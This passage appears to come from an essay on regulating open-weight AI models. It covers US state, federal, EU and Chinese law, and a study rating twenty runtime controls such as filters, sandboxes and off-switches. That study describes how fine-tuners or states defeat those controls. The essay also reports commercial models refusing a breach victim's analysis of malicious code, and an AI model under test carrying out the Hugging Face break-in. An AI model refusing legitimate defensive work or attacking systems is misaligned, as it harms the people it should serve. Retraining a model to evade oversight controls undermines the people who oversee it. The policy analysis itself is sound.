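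California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

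SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models or forbid anyone to release them. It seems to leave out people who fine-tune someone else's model, because it counts the computing power a developer used itself. The revenue test can also exclude capable foreign companies. Z.ai reported revenue of about $43 million for 2024, so it would have had to grow more than tenfold in a year to face the duties for large developers in 2026.

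New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been the most important rule in either state for open weights, because developers can't prevent misuse after release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

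Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The federal government has mostly not restricted open weights under either Biden or Trump. A 2024 Commerce Department report recommended monitoring for risks instead of restricting release. An export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. CAISI tests open models, including GLM-5.2, but its findings do not bind developers.

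China regulates services more than weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They therefore don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad, and Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was its own decision. The rules can still affect foreign users indirectly, because if a company trains a model to avoid political subjects so that it passes the assessment, people abroad who download the weights get a model with the same training.

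| Rules | If the developer is abroad | If the user is offline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Apply if the model is on the EU market, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no business there | Recalls don't reach existing copies, and private users have almost no duties |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Contain no general exemption, but a state must bring the company before its courts | The user has no duties, and the developer may never learn of an incident |
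| US federal rules | Affect foreign companies mainly through export controls on chips | Ordinary criminal law applies to what the user does |
| China's 2023 rules | Authorities can have a foreign service blocked | Private use is not a public service |

All of these laws mainly regulate what companies do before or during a release. They can improve the file that people download but have very little effect on what happens to it afterwards.

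### How responsibility gets lost

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that people usually test AI models one at a time, although harm often comes from several parts working together. Its example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee having a bad day writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software reads both and wrongly predicts a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a reply based on that prediction, and the employer ends up with a formal report about the employee.

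Each part may have worked as its maker intended. But each company sees and controls only its own part, so no one can easily tell which one to fix. Neumann and Singh point out that open weights only partly solve this. An investigator can inspect the model but may know nothing about the instructions, filters and databases around it. They offer an argument, not a measurement of how often such failures happen, but it applies well to local models, which can pass through many hands:

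1. A developer tests a model, publishes the weights and warns people not to use it for medical advice.
2. A volunteer compresses the weights to fit on a laptop and uploads the smaller file to a hub.
3. An app maker combines that file with a runtime and tells the model to keep its answers short.
4. A parent asks the app how much medicine to give a child, and the answer is wrong.

The developer tested the full version, not the compressed one. The volunteer may have tested nothing, and the hub only stored the file. The app maker may have cut out a warning by asking for short answers. The parent saw none of this. An investigator could ask each version the same question, but runtimes usually pick tokens partly at random, so the mistake may not happen again. There may be no record of the original answer unless the app kept a log.

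European law gives part of this responsibility to the app maker. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that sells a defective app can be liable for injuries even if the defect came from a free component. The directive exempts free software supplied outside any business. This division is reasonable because the app maker chose the components and could have tested them together. If the parent had put the same free parts together at home, there would probably be nobody to sue. It's also unclear whether courts will treat one wrong answer as a defect.

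Under the AI Act, a company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, such as software that screens job applicants, takes over as the provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, explain known faults and give access for testing, unless it clearly said that nobody should use its system this way.

Component suppliers must also agree in writing to share what the maker of a high-risk system needs. Free tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The rule therefore doesn't require the maintainers of llama.cpp to share anything with the app maker, but it may require the model's developer to share a good deal. These rules don't apply to job screening and similar uses until December 2027.

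### Twenty controls and whom they can restrain

These laws assume that some company can still act. Ansari examined what such a company could do while a model is running. The main compute thresholds don't cover this stage because they count only training. The study covers six ways to monitor use, such as counting tokens and identifying accounts; seven ways to verify what happened, including signed records of an agent's actions; and seven ways to enforce limits, such as filters, sandboxes and off-switches.

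Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, using public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating where the evidence was unclear.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 | Rate limits, output filters, account identification |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside a protected chip |
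| Requires research | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a certain model gave an answer |
| Speculative | No working version exists | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

The fifteen controls count as deployable because their technical foundations are in commercial use, which doesn't mean they are ready to enforce a law. For example, test reporting is included because providers already publish the results of tests on their models. But no provider signs those results in a way that would let an outsider detect changes, so a regulator would have to trust the company.

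Ansari then asked how well each control works against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the twenty controls were adequate against a user with low capability, six against one with medium capability and three against one with high capability. None was adequate against a state that deploys a model itself. Seventeen failed outright, because the state can run the model on its own computers and control the logs, filters and limits.

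The other three (attestation, signed records of tool use, and rate limits) gave partial protection. Ansari includes rate limits because, he argues, even a state must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This is doubtful for a state that has its own data centre and an open-weight model, since it doesn't need a platform.

Fine-tuners caused a different problem because they can retrain a model so that controls that depend on its behaviour no longer work. Output filtering failed against a moderately capable fine-tuner, while tool permissions, sandboxes and off-switches failed against a highly capable one. These ratings are deliberately harsh because they treat each control as if it depended on the model. Ansari notes that a separate filter, an account limit or a suspension can still work if the fine-tuner does not control the platform that runs it.

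On a home computer, the fine-tuner usually does control it. Ansari took the evidence from commercial services and did not rate local deployment separately, so the "fifteen of twenty" figure does not measure how many controls work on a laptop.

For models that run offline, Ansari falls back on hardware controls, which are also limited on a laptop. Losing provider-run controls matters most for countries without large AI companies. They cannot regulate how developers train models, so Ansari sees rules on use as the only effective option many of them have, and local inference weakens those rules too.

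### The dispute over open weights

People who want developers to keep control of their most capable models argue mainly that a company can release a model later but can't take a release back, so it has good reason to wait when it is unsure. They also fear that a handful of people could misuse a model to cause severe harm, such as by engineering a disease or attacking a power grid.

A provider that hosts its model can examine its records and close the account of someone who misuses it, but keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

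Supporters of open weights answer that whoever controls a model also has power over the people who use it. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a hosted model, the company running it can read her prompts, and a government can ask the company for them. She may also be unable to pay, because many people under authoritarian governments lack a bank card the company accepts. If she runs a local model instead, she doesn't need an account or permission.

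This is a strong argument, although Gladstein overstates it by calling open weights the only safe option. A hosted service could run inside protected hardware that its staff cannot read, though the dissident would have to trust its design. The police may also seize her laptop and read her conversations. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents that activists need. Activists with only a phone therefore gain much less than those with a powerful computer.

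Competition is another concern. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems. Hall also reports that in August seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models from China. OpenRouter sells access to hosted models, so the figure shows that customers like cheap alternatives but doesn't show that they run them on their own machines. Closed developers and supporters of open models both have commercial interests. Closed developers benefit if rivals cannot give models away, while Nvidia benefits when more people buy chips to run open models. Gladstein writes that Nvidia has now bought Hugging Face.

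In the best-known example of defensive use, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the intruder's malicious code. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

Those models could not tell that the person asking was the victim. Hosted providers can reduce this problem by approving security researchers in advance. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some already do this for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get access. A company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

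The episode also supports the case for caution. The intruder was a closed model under test, and if its weights had been public, anyone could have used it to attack Hugging Face. The defenders managed with an open model that was behind the frontier, since they needed a model that no provider could stop them from using more than they needed the best one available.

The strongest reply from supporters of restrictions is that existing open models won't disappear if a developer holds back a new one. The dissident can keep using them to plan protests, and the investigators can keep using them to read malicious code. A developer could also publish a version with fewer dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Waiting delays progress for most users by a few months, but a developer can't undo a mistaken release.

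Stoica gives the best opposing argument by asking, "What's the alternative?" If American companies withhold their model weights, attackers can use comparable models from elsewhere, so the restriction mainly affects people who obey it. A government that could decide who gets a capable model could also use that power against its critics.

A simple comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Delaying a release by m months is worthwhile if

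p × d × H > m × B,

where p is the chance that the model has a serious hidden danger, d is the chance that the delay lets people find and reduce it, H is the extra harm that an immediate release would cause, and B is the benefit that users lose each month. Gladstein thinks B is large, especially for people whom hosted services exclude. Stoica's argument is that H is small when similar models are already available. Supporters of restrictions think H could be enormous.

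Stoica's point is convincing for a model no more dangerous than those people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because no substitute exists yet. The case for delay is therefore strongest for a few releases, and it applies to whichever company is about to publish the most capable open model, whether in China or the United States.
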